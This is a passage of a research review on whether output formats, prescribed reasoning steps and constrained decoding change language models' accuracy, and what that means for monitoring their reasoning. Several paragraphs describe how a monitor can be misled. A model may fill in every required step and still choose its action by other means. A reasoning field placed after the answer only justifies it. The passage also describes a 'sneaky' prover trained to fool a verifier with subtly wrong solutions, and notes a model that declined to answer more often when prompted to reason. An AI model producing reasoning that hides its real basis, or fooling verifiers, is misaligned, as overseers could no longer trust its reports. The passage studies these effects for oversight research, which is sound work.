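Fan also asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose, which lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 8.6 points. The remaining 19 or so points of its loss came from the JSON itself. GPT-4o-mini never reached the token limit, so truncation doesn't explain the loss. Across the four models and four benchmarks, the more capable the model was, the less the format hurt it, and this trend was statistically significant.

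This evidence has two problems. When Fan later reran Sonnet with the full template, it scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service, because Sonnet's other scores stayed the same, but the finding that the format doesn't hurt a strong model depends on that explanation. Sonnet and Haiku also scored almost the same when no format was imposed, so accuracy on these problems doesn't measure whatever protected Sonnet, which Fan calls spare capacity.

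*The Format Tax* reports smaller effects in the same direction. When the prompt requested a format but nothing enforced it, OLMo 3.1 32B lost 0.9 points on average and the 7B model from the same series lost 3.5. Qwen3-32B lost 5.8 and Qwen3-8B lost 6.6. Three recent closed models gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points.

Even if formats harm stronger models' performance less on a fixed set of tasks, the harm may not be smaller in use, because people give stronger models harder work. Fan found that formats reduced performance only slightly on tasks that were easy for a model and most on tasks near the limit of its ability. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than the four in the table, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% under JSON on problems from the AIME, a competition for school students. With extended thinking, which lets it reason privately first, it scored 94.7% under JSON.

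Letting weaker models reason freely before formatting also recovered most of the loss, both in Fan's tests and in *The Format Tax*. This doesn't reveal the cause, since a free phase would also help if the format imposed a conflicting method or an unfamiliar style. Even if compliance is easier, models may not comply, because many have low CoT controllability, meaning little ability to shape their written reasoning on request. *ReasonIF* found that compliance with such instructions was positively correlated with accuracy, and warned that compliance may be unreliable on hard problems.

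### Tasks that people do better without words

In the most direct test of the human analogy, Liu, Geng and colleagues (*Mind Your Step (by Step)*, 2024) took six psychology tasks on which thinking in words makes people perform worse and gave them to models with and without a CoT. The CoT also made models perform worse on three of the six.

In one experiment, a model saw 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them. People can often do this without being able to say how. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% with a chain of thought. In another experiment, models had to find a second picture of the same face among five similar ones, and all six models scored lower with a chain of thought.

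The third task shows most clearly why reasoning can hurt. Models learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the group 80% of the time, and the license plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly, but 12.5 with a CoT. With a CoT, its accuracy stuck at about eight out of ten, as if it kept applying the 80% rule. Firmly instructing it to match license plates removed the disadvantage, so the harm came from the method the model used by default when it reasoned.

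In the other three tasks, models did not show the harm that verbal reasoning causes in people. Explaining how two contradictory statements could both be true makes people worse at spotting the contradiction, but a CoT raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of statements from 53.2% to 93.9%. Liu and colleagues point out that models have seen a great deal of formal logic in training, while the human participants had none. People are better at judging how far a glass can tilt before it spills when they imagine the movement than when they reason in words. Models have no sense of movement to draw on, and a CoT made no reliable difference. People also choose worse apartments when they deliberate over dozens of facts they saw for four seconds each. The models had all the facts in their context and mostly chose better with a CoT.

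On the letter-string task, using a CoT removed nearly the same proportion of each model's margin over guessing, 62% for GPT-4o and 56% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o lost 23.1 points and Llama only 2.0, but Llama scored just 53.5% without a CoT on a task where guessing gives 50%, so it had almost nothing to lose. The difference in points is therefore weak evidence that the harm grows with competence.

Later studies have found that reasoning can both hurt and help. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) had models infer hidden rules in chess, poker, dice games and blackjack. Reasoning models often did worse than ordinary ones, but better-structured steps improved their accuracy. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), turning on reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on letter-by-letter tasks from 95.2% to 88.6% and made no difference to Gemma4-31B.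 In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), three of the larger 2026 models gained 7 to 12 points from reasoning when they classified astronomical events. Difficulty may explain some of the variation. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that reasoning lowered scores in 14% of comparisons on a detailed emotion task and in 36% to 57% on simpler sentiment judgments.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the theory behind the letter-string result. If reasoning weakens learned associations in general, it should weaken stereotypes, such as the link between men's names and careers. Reasoning weakened stereotypes strongly in Claude Opus 4.1 but hardly at all in Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. It didn't weaken non-social associations, such as the negative flavor that the word "cause" gets from appearing mostly next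 to words like "damage". The theory, which comes from human psychology, had predicted that it would, so the theory can suggest where to look for harm in models but can't replace testing them.

These studies all compare reasoning with little or no reasoning, so they are much more relevant to requiring a model to write out its reasoning than to choosing between numbered steps and free prose.

### A scaffold that helped human teachers

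*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold (temporary support meant to be withdrawn) that was already known to help people. The participant plays a teacher who sees a network of points joined by one-way links, with a reward at each point. A student who knows only some of the links has taken the best route they could find. The teacher may reveal one link, and scores well if that link would improve the student's next route as much as possible.

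When teaching, some people infer what the student doesn't know, while others simply point out a link between high rewards. In an earlier human experiment, one group first had to mark three links that the student probably didn't know. This group taught better, even after the marking step was removed. Harootonian and colleagues gave the same exercise to 12 models, with 15 practice rounds followed by five test rounds without the marking step.

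The models marked sensible links but didn't reliably teach better afterwards, and some taught worse. The decline was clearest with another version of the scaffold, in which they marked the links with the highest rewards. Some models taught worse even during practice, right after marking the links.

This resembles expertise reversal, because most of the models already taught in roughly the optimal way without help and had little to gain. Harootonian and colleagues suggest instead that the models may have treated the marking as a separate task, unrelated to the choice that followed. The study doesn't settle which explanation is right, since it doesn't show that better teachers were harmed more. The second is more troubling for oversight, because a model could fill in every required step correctly and still choose its action in some other way.

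### Comparing models on the same questions

To recognise a reversal, researchers need several models of different competence, each answering the same questions both freely and under the same format. They can then compare the results question by question. Of the 133 AIME problems that Fan gave Opus 4.7, the model solved ten only when answering freely and three only under JSON. The other 120 had the same result in both conditions, so they don't show which was better. If the format made no difference, a split at least as uneven as ten to three would still occur about 9% of the time, so the 5.3-point drop under JSON could be chance.

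Comparing a format's effect on two models takes even more data. Suppose the format changes the outcome on 10% of 500 questions for each model. The margin of error is then about 2.8 points for the format's effect on one model's score, and about 3.9 points for the difference between its effects on the two models. Researchers would need nearly 8,000 questions to reduce the margin on that difference to one point.

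Research on human learners shows why effects in weak and strong groups need to be compared directly. *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* (Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues, 2022) describes a study that compared only the bottom and top quarters of students. The least knowledgeable learned better from correct examples and the most knowledgeable from flawed ones. But the study hadn't tested whether the effect differed between the groups, and an analysis that used every student's score found no significant interaction. In language models, a significant benefit in a weak model and a significant loss in a strong one would support the claim of a reversal, but a significant benefit in one and an unclear result in the other would be very little evidence for it.

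Models also differ in more than competence, including how often they saw JSON in training, so different sizes of one model family make a cleaner comparison than rival companies' products. The questions should also cover a wide range of difficulty. If formats hurt most near the limit of a model's ability, the harm on any one test will rise and then fall as models improve, so comparing only two models could show either trend.

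### When a ceiling hides a benefit

A format's benefit can seem to vanish when the test is too easy for the strong model. In the invented scores below, the first two rows show a weak and a strong model that the format helps, and the third shows a strong model that it actually harms.

| Model | Free (%) | Formatted (%) | Change in points | Errors, formatted ÷ free | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
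| Weak | 60 | 75 | +15 | 0.63 | +0.69 |
| Strong, helped | 96 | 98 | +2 | 0.50 | +0.71 |
| Strong, harmed | 96 | 94 | −2 | 1.50 | −0.43 |

In percentage points, the benefit shrinks from 15 to 2. But the strong model had only four points left to gain, and the format removed half of its errors, compared with three eighths of the weak model's. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. For a proportion p of correct answers:

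log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

On this scale the two benefits are almost equal. The same data can therefore make the benefit appear to shrink, grow or stay the same, depending on how it is calculated.

The weak claim is that a format helps less, or harms more, as models become more competent. It is measured in percentage points, so a ceiling on scores can make it true even when the format works equally well for every model. The strong claim, that the format helps weak models and harms strong ones, is safer because a format that lowers a model's score lowers it on all three scales. Changing the scale therefore can't make a helpful format look harmful.

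In the face-recognition results of Liu and colleagues, which model appears to be hurt more by a chain of thought depends on the measure. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, while that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the task, fell from 97.8% to 94.8%. GPT-4o lost more percentage points, but Sonnet lost more in log-odds, and its errors more than doubled while GPT-4o's rose by about a third.

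Percentage points suit someone who wants to know how many more tasks will fail. A developer whose model runs unattended may care more that failures have doubled. Log-odds help in comparing models but become unreliable when scores are near 100%. On a test of 100 questions, for example, 96% and 98% differ by only two answers. Harder questions are a better solution because they give the strong model room to improve or decline.

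### Scoring errors that look like reversals

Researchers usually score answers with a program that searches the text for the final answer, so a format can affect whether the program finds the answer as well as how the model reasons. In *The Format Tax*, the program marked "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" wrong because the reference answer was "3,5,7". When an AI judge scored the answers instead, the average drop in score from requiring a format fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points on one mathematics benchmark. The program had wrongly rejected 10.5% of the answers in Markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists, but only 3.3% of those written without a required format.

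The error can also favor the format. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed language, found that some models seemed to improve with shorter outputs partly because the scoring program could find their answers more often. For one small model, Gemma-4-E4B, the program found an answer in only 49% of the ordinary responses to a set of science questions and counted the rest as wrong.

Small models often have more trouble than large ones stating an answer where a program can find it. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on a set of graduate-level science questions, the program failed to find 12.5% of answers from the smallest Gemma-3 model and 3.6% from the largest. The Apertus models are one exception, with failure rates of 4.9% for the smaller model and 21.2% for the larger. Where the usual pattern holds, a format that puts the answer in a labeled field will appear to help weak models most,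 even if it doesn't improve any model's reasoning. Researchers can catch this by reporting how often the program fails to find each model's answers, with and without the format.

Wrong reference answers mainly distort the results of strong models. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found translation errors that changed models' answers in a multilingual set of mathematics problems. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer. A strong model makes 20 real mistakes when it reasons freely and 10 under a format, so the format halves its errors. But the benchmark also marks its correct answers to the 20 faulty questions wrong, so its measured errors fall by only a quarter, from 40 to 30. The faulty questions would hardly affect the results of a weak model with 400 real mistakes. Researchers can find many of these questions by checking those to which every strong model gives the same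 "wrong" answer.

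## Do prescribed steps and strict formats help weaker models and hurt stronger ones?

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) makes the most direct claim of an expertise reversal in language models. Khan gave three OpenAI models the same school arithmetic problems under three prompts. The most restrictive prompt worked best on the two older models but not on the newest, a pattern Khan calls the Prompting Inversion.

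### The Prompting Inversion

The problems came from GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 grade-school word problems with numerical answers. One prompt contained only the question, and another added "Let's think step-by-step" to request a CoT. The third, which Khan named Sculpting, gave the model the role of a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and four rules. The model had to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid outside common sense and real-world knowledge, show every step of the arithmetic, and write "Final Answer:" before its answer.

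Khan tried all three prompts on a sample of 100 problems, then ran GPT-5 on the 1,317 problems whose reference answers a program could read. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini (100) | GPT-4o (100) | GPT-5 (100) | GPT-5 (1,317) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86 | 88 | 97 | 94.00 |
| Plain CoT | 91 | 93 | 99 | 96.36 |
| Sculpting | 93 | 97 | 97 | 94.00 |

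Khan's explanation is that the rules keep a mid-level model from bringing in misleading common sense, but make a stronger model read ordinary language too literally. In one problem that shows the benefit, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. She has invited 16 people and bags cost $2 each, so the answer is 12 bags, or $24. With plain CoT, GPT-4o first reduced the 16 guests to 12 and then multiplied by 0.75 again, which gave nine bags and $18. Under Sculpting, it applied the 0.75 once, as the problem says.

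Sculpting also hurt GPT-5 on a problem in which Suzy's iPhone is one year old, Ben's is "two times older" than Suzy's, and Brandon's is four times older than Ben's. Most people would take this to mean that Ben's phone is two years old and Brandon's is eight, which is the reference answer and the one GPT-5 gave with plain CoT. Under Sculpting, GPT-5 took "two times older" to mean older by twice the age of Suzy's phone, which made Ben's phone 1 + 2 = 3 years old. The same reading would make Brandon's 3 + 12 = 15, but Khan records the model's answer as 12, which is what the ordinary reading of the second comparison gives (4 × 3).

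### How strong the evidence is

The gain on GPT-4o comes from four problems that the model got right with Sculpting and wrong with plain CoT, and it never did the reverse. If the two prompts were equally good, a four-to-none split in either direction would still happen one time in eight. The gain on GPT-4o-mini is only two problems.

The evidence for a loss on GPT-5 is much stronger. GPT-5 made 79 errors with Sculpting and 48 with plain CoT. Khan doesn't report how many problems it got wrong with both prompts, but even if there were none, a split as uneven as 79 to 48 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Khan ran each problem only once, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

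The examples also support the explanation less than Khan suggests. Besides the gift bags, Khan discusses three problems to show how the rules helped GPT-4o. With plain CoT, the model got two of them right. On the third, it had to continue the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. It answered 17, which Khan marks wrong because the reference answer is 18. But the terms rise by 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next one should be 17.

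Scoring may have contributed too. Khan's program looked first for the words "Final Answer:", which only the Sculpting prompt required. If it found neither those words nor a boxed answer, it took the last number in the response. An early version that always took the last number had misread about 15% of answers. Khan reports a success rate above 99% for the final version, but one or two misread answers would matter when the gain is only four answers.

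The inversion appears only when Sculpting is compared with plain CoT, where it went from a four-point gain on GPT-4o to a loss of 2.36 points on GPT-5. Compared with the question alone, it went from a nine-point gain to zero, since GPT-5 solved the same number of problems (1,238) with each prompt. On both baselines, the benefit rose from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o before disappearing on GPT-5. GPT-5 is also a reasoning model, unlike the other two, so it differs from them in more than competence.

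For oversight, the main problem is that the rules go beyond what a monitor needs, which is for the model to show its steps. They also ban common sense, and all three of the GPT-5 errors that Khan describes in detail came from that ban or from the instruction to use only the given numbers. In one, the model refused to say what a lemonade stand earned because "the same price" might mean the same daily total. Khan didn't test the rules separately, so the study can't show whether requiring the model to write out the arithmetic would have reduced accuracy by itself.

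### A scaffold for factual accuracy

*Humains-Junior* (Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron, 2025), from the same month, found a different pattern with a prompt closer to what a monitor might want. When answering questions from a supplied document, the model first writes an analysis comparing what it already believes with what the document establishes, and then writes its response. Three AI judges mark whether the response stays within the document.

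| Model | Without scaffold (%) | With scaffold (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55.0 | 58.5 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 | 62.3 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5 | 85.3 | +11.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3 | 74.0 | −0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.7 | 81.3 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3 | 93.3 | +5.0 |

The changes don't shrink from the top of the table to the bottom, as they would if scaffolds mainly helped weak models. The strongest model gained five points, one of the weakest lost five, and two models with nearly equal starting scores, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ended up 11 points apart.

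The individual figures are uncertain. Phi-3.5 answered 500 questions and the other models only 100, so changes of a few points could be due to chance. Even Phi-3.5's gain wasn't statistically significant. The study elsewhere gives GPT-4o's baseline on 100 questions as 78%, which would reduce its gain to about seven points. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also saw three worked examples in the prompt, while the other models saw one. The scaffold's developers ran the evaluation.

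Their account of the small models is still useful because it contradicts the usual view that prescribed steps help beginners. They say that GPT-4o-mini got worse because it didn't reliably follow the scaffold. They then trained Phi-3.5 on customer-service conversations in which other models had used the scaffold. After training, Phi-3.5 still scored 55.0% without the scaffold, but it scored 72.7% with it. The training had apparently taught it to use the scaffold but nothing else that the test measured. Some formats may therefore help only models that are already good enough, or specially trained, to follow them.

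### The declining value of asking for reasoning

Asking a model to think step by step has lost much of its effect. In a 2025 Wharton School report cited in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), Meincke and colleagues ran each question 25 times and found that the request helped models without reasoning training, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to reasoning models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports a similar decline among ordinary models of seven to eight billion parameters, though only on GSM8K. It attributes the decline to newer models writing out their reasoning without being asked.

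A model can benefit less from being asked to reason even when reasoning itself is just as useful to it. Suppose a weak model and a strong one both score 50% when told to give only the answer and 80% when asked to reason. Given the bare question, the weak model answers at once and scores 50%, while the strong one reasons unprompted and scores 80%. Asking for reasoning then adds 30 points for both models compared with asking for only the answer, but compared with the bare question it adds 30 points for the weak model and none for the strong one. For this reason, *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* lists the baseline behind each earlier claim, and the baselines vary widely.

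The decline therefore fits the weak claim, that a format's effect gets worse as models improve, but only because strong models already do what the prompt asks. Requiring a CoT from such a model neither helps nor hurts its performance.

CoT prompts can still hurt newer models' performance, but they don't consistently hurt the strongest models. On a planning task in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), a CoT prompt helped GPT-5-Thinking but hurt the weaker GPT-5-mini, which is the opposite of an expertise reversal. With the prompt, GPT-5-mini was much more likely to ask for clarification or decline to give a solution. The prompt also hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance.

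*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested 13 models on spatial relationships at six levels. At one level, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points, while the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B improved. At the highest level, most of the open models lost 14 to 27 points, largely because they failed to put their answers in the required JSON format rather than because their spatial reasoning got worse. When the models reasoned first, 11 of the 13 produced valid JSON less often, and Mistral-7B's rate fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

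### Longer rules and shorter answers

The best support for Khan's pattern outside arithmetic comes from AI tutoring. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) found that about 300 lines of detailed rules written for a weak Qwen model improved that model but made stronger ones worse than they were without the rules. Milder edits that permitted behaviors rather than dictating them were safe for weak models but helped them less. However, the rules were tuned to the weak model's particular faults, and a prompt fitted to one model may suit another badly even if the two are equally capable. A fair test would also tune rules to the strong model and try them on the weak one.

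Creative writing gave the reverse result. In *Beyond Poetry* (2026), five models wrote maqamat, a classical Arabic genre. Structured prompts and prompts with examples destabilized the weaker open models, while GPT-5.4-mini performed about equally well under every prompt. GPT-4o gained the most from examples.

A rule can also help large models by making them write less. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 problems on which large models did worse than small ones under ordinary prompts. When the prompt required brevity, Llama-3.1-405B's score on these problems rose from 41.5% to 67.2%, and large models overtook small ones. Some of that rise would probably have happened on a second try with the ordinary prompt, because problems chosen for a model's poor results include some on which it was merely unlucky.

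In this result, a format helped strong models most, which is evidence against the idea that imposed formats in general hold them back. The result is less reassuring for oversight, because monitoring usually calls for more writing. If large models do better when they write less, requiring them to spell out every step could hurt their performance more than it hurts that of small models.

### How constrained decoding works

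Constrained decoding, the use of decoding rules to enforce a format, works by token masking. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software sets the probability of the tokens that the grammar forbids to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one. As *Constrained Decoding* writes it, in slightly simpler notation:

P(token | rule) = P(token) ÷ Z, for each allowed token

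Here Z is the total probability that the model had given to all the allowed tokens.

Suppose a model has finished reasoning about the gift bags and must fill in a field that accepts only digits. It assigns 60% probability to "24", 20% to "18" and 20% to a dollar sign. The mask removes the dollar sign, so Z is 0.8. The probability of "24" rises to 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 75%, and that of "18" to 25%.

*Constrained Decoding* uses this to prove that masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the grammar allows the correct answer. The probability of a whole answer under the rule is its original probability divided by the product of the Z values along the way. Each Z is at most one, so dividing by them can't lower the probability. The proof also counts a correct answer as wrong if the software can't read its format.

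When the grammar covers the reasoning as well as the answer, it can block some routes to the right result, so the paper concludes that it could help or hurt. In the paper's own tests, forcing models to open with "Let's think step by step" generally raised accuracy but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's by 6.6 points on one competition. *The Format Tax* also points out that masking checks only whether the next token is legal, not whether the text it leads to is any good.

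The order of the fields can matter more than the masking. A model writes from left to right, so written reasoning can influence an answer only if it comes first. For example, a task might ask for the last letters of the names Ian, Peter, Bernard and Stephen. A model that reasons first can write down N, R, D and N one at a time, then copy them into the answer. If the answer field comes first, the model must produce all four letters without writing any reasoning first, and the reasoning it adds afterwards can only justify the result. A monitor would then see a tidy explanation that played no part in producing the answer.

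### The dispute over JSON

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the study that started the debate, compared free answers with structured ones in five models of the time. Structure tended to lower scores on reasoning tasks, and stricter structure lowered them more. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo did far worse in JSON mode, a setting that makes the output valid JSON. In that mode, it put the answer before the reasoning in every response.

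On tasks that involved choosing from a list, such as picking one of 49 diagnoses, JSON mode often matched or beat free text. Tam and colleagues suggest that it helped by narrowing the possible answers.

Their GSM8K results for four of the models show how much the effect of the same request can vary. The schema here was part of the prompt, and scores are percentages.

| Model | Free text | JSON, no schema | JSON with schema |
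|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

The strongest model lost nothing and the two weakest lost about 26 points each, which suggests that the format hurts stronger models less. Claude 3 Haiku, the second strongest, doesn't fit this pattern because it lost 63 points. But Tam and colleagues report that the software couldn't parse 60% of Haiku's JSON answers on this benchmark, which could account for nearly all of that loss. They argue that parsing errors weren't the main reason for the gaps overall, and for some models they clearly weren't.

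Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, a November 2024 post on the blog of .txt, a company that develops structured-generation software. He mainly objected that the free and structured conditions had used different prompts. One prompt for the JSON condition included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields. In another condition, the worked example had two names, but every question had four.

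Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Structure raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on last letters, and from 41% to 44% on a task about shuffled objects. The last-letter task had 150 questions, so its four-point gain is about six questions.

His last-letter comparison also addresses a narrower question than Tam and colleagues asked. The prompt requested JSON in both of his conditions, and the only difference was whether software enforced it. The comparison therefore shows that enforcing the format by masking did no harm, but not whether asking for JSON affects performance. In a later check, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), an independent blogger accepted Kurt's criticisms but still concluded that structure can hurt.

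The larger 2026 experiments, *The Format Tax* and *Constrained Decoding*, mostly reconciled the two sides. Both found that asking for a format does more harm than enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, asking for a format lowered the accuracy of six open models by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by only another 1.6 points and raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Kurt was largely right about masking, and Tam and colleagues were right that structured reasoning often does worse than free reasoning.

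An experiment in *The Constraint Tax* is an exception. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned requests for meetings into calendar entries. Every output was valid both when the prompt merely asked for JSON and when software enforced the same structure, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. The enforced grammar may have caused them by ruling out the model's usual way of writing the entry, perhaps its spacing or field order, and pushing it into less familiar text. In that case, the proof that masking is harmless wouldn't apply.

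### Does the cost of JSON rise or fall as models improve?

*The Format Tax* tested the widest range of models. The table shows the results already mentioned alongside those for the paper's other models, ordered by average score on three reasoning benchmarks when the models answered freely. The score lost to formatting is averaged over JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, which were requested in the prompt but not enforced.

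| Model | Free score (%) | Format cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | 5.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | −2.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | 0.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | −2.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | −1.2 |

As models get stronger, the drop in score from a prescribed format first grows and then shrinks. The weakest model's score could not fall much, since it was below chance on one benchmark even without the format. The models in the middle lost the most, and the four strongest lost almost nothing or gained. A researcher who tested only SmolLM3 and Qwen3-8B would have reported that stronger models lose more, and one who tested only Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 would have reported that they lose less.

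Three of the four strongest models are closed, and their developers may have trained them heavily on structured output. The study can't separate the effect of such training from that of general competence. GPT-5.4-nano is more accurate and less affected than GPT-5-nano, an older model from the same developer, but either explanation fits this difference.

Prescribed structure helped two of the stronger models in the study, GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly on logic puzzles, where some formats added more than ten points. The researchers read 100 cases per model in which only the structured answer was right, and found that most of the free answers contained real reasoning errors. The template seems to have made the models work through the clues more reliably.

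Results also change with the setup. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained slightly here but lost 36 points in Fan's experiment, which used a more elaborate template and a tight token limit.

Smaller studies show no consistent trend either. In *The Constraint Tax*, enforcing a schema lowered Qwen2.5 models' scores by 11.9 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 20.0 at 1.5 billion and 15.3 at 3 billion. SmolLM2-1.7B scored higher with enforcement because it often produced broken JSON without it.

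*Constrained Decoding* reports opposite results for two generations of one model family. The table compares their scores on the last-letter task when they reasoned inside a JSON field and when they reasoned freely and a second model extracted the answer. Software enforced the answer's format in both cases.

| Model | Free reasoning (%) | Reasoning in JSON (%) | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.1 | 45.4 | 20.7 |
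| Qwen3-4B | 60.4 | 41.9 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.4 | 78.4 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.7 | 69.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86.9 | 71.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9 | 77.0 | 12.9 |

In the older generation, the loss from using JSON shrinks as models get larger and eventually becomes a gain. In the newer generation, the smallest model loses nothing and the larger two lose substantially, as the hypothesis predicts. But those two models' JSON scores had a standard deviation of 27 or 28 points across only three prompt wordings, so one bad wording could have caused the entire loss.

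Tasks that need little reasoning are a better measure of compliance. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) had five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters generate records, extract data and call functions. Enforcing the schema raised the accuracy of the content in four of them, for instance from 77% to 99% in Llama 3.2 1B. The fifth and largest model, Qwen3-4B, already scored 100% without enforcement, so the test could not show any benefit.

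Some of the repaired outputs were correct only in form. One task required a web search followed by an email. Under enforcement, the Llama 1B model made both calls with every required field present and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A monitor that only checks whether each required part of a format is present would have passed it too.

Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, tested 21 models on writing out data records and concludes that constrained decoding helps weak models and often degrades strong ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 0% correct on the first attempt to 75%, while Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5% to 35%. But Hermes-4-70B, a smaller model from the same developer, also lost 37.5 points, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, gpt-oss-120b and the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder lost nothing. The problem therefore looks specific to Hermes and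 a few other models. The benchmark also had only four different records, each repeated ten times, so failing on two is enough to halve a model's score.

On balance, the evidence suggests that strict output formats hurt the most capable models tested less than weaker ones, though there are many exceptions. Most of the models tested are small or well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and few of the benchmarks were hard for the strongest of them. GSM8K leaves especially little room for improvement. GPT-4o-mini scored 94.6% on it in free text when Tam and colleagues tested it, slightly more than GPT-5 scored in Khan's test when given only the question.

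### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Letting a model reason freely before it formats the answer prevents most of the drop in scores. When Tam and colleagues had models answer in ordinary language and then convert the answer to the required format, the scores were nearly the same as for free-form answers. In *The Format Tax*, a separate formatting pass brought six open models to within about a point of their free-form scores, or above them, in 17 of 18 model-benchmark combinations. Compared with formatting in one pass, it significantly improved 42 of 72 results and worsened two. In the calendar experiment, reformatting the finished answer kept accuracy at 91.5%.

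The second pass roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposes a method that uses fewer tokens, in which the model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token and the software then switches on the grammar. This added fewer than 15 tokens in the tests in *Constrained Decoding*.

A reasoning model can do the same thing within a single response by thinking privately first. In *The Format Tax*, turning on private reasoning improved 43 of the 72 results, by more on average than the second pass did, but worsened 11. It didn't help with writing, where there is no short answer to work out first and format later. When models had to write essays and other texts in LaTeX, judges rated the prose lower even after the researchers had stripped out the markup, and private reasoning sometimes widened the gap. A second pass recovered part of the loss.

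The remedy works because the format barely affects the reasoning. In the same study, models thought for about as long on a given question whether or not the prompt asked for a format, and at most 3% of the sentences in their private reasoning mentioned formatting. The remedy therefore suits a program that needs to find the answer in a labeled field, but it does little for a monitor, because the reasoning it has to read is as unstructured as before.

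## Does training a model to reason legibly lower its accuracy?

Prompts and decoding rules do little to change most reasoning models' private CoT, but training can change it. To measure how much this training lowers accuracy, researchers have to compare a model rewarded only for right answers with one also rewarded for good reasoning.

### The prover-verifier game

The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), in which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained two models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions. The smaller model, the verifier, had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute and scored how likely each solution was to be correct. The prover had no private chain of thought, so its solution was also its reasoning.

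In each round of training, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem. The prover was then trained by reinforcement learning to play either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its prompt. Both roles earned reward for convincing the verifier, the helpful one with correct solutions and the sneaky one with wrong solutions.

The sneaky prover's solutions then went into the verifier's training data for the next round, and both models started again from their original weights. Errors that had fooled the verifier before stopped working, so the sneaky prover had to find subtler ones. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution used the right steps but calculated 5 × 9 as 36. A later one got its arithmetic right but made Shawna five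 times as old as Aliya, which gave her father's age as 75.

The reward that worked best prioritized convincing the verifier over answering correctly. The helpful prover received a fixed penalty for any solution that the verifier scored below the batch average, even if the answer was correct. This penalty is one way the game could lower accuracy.

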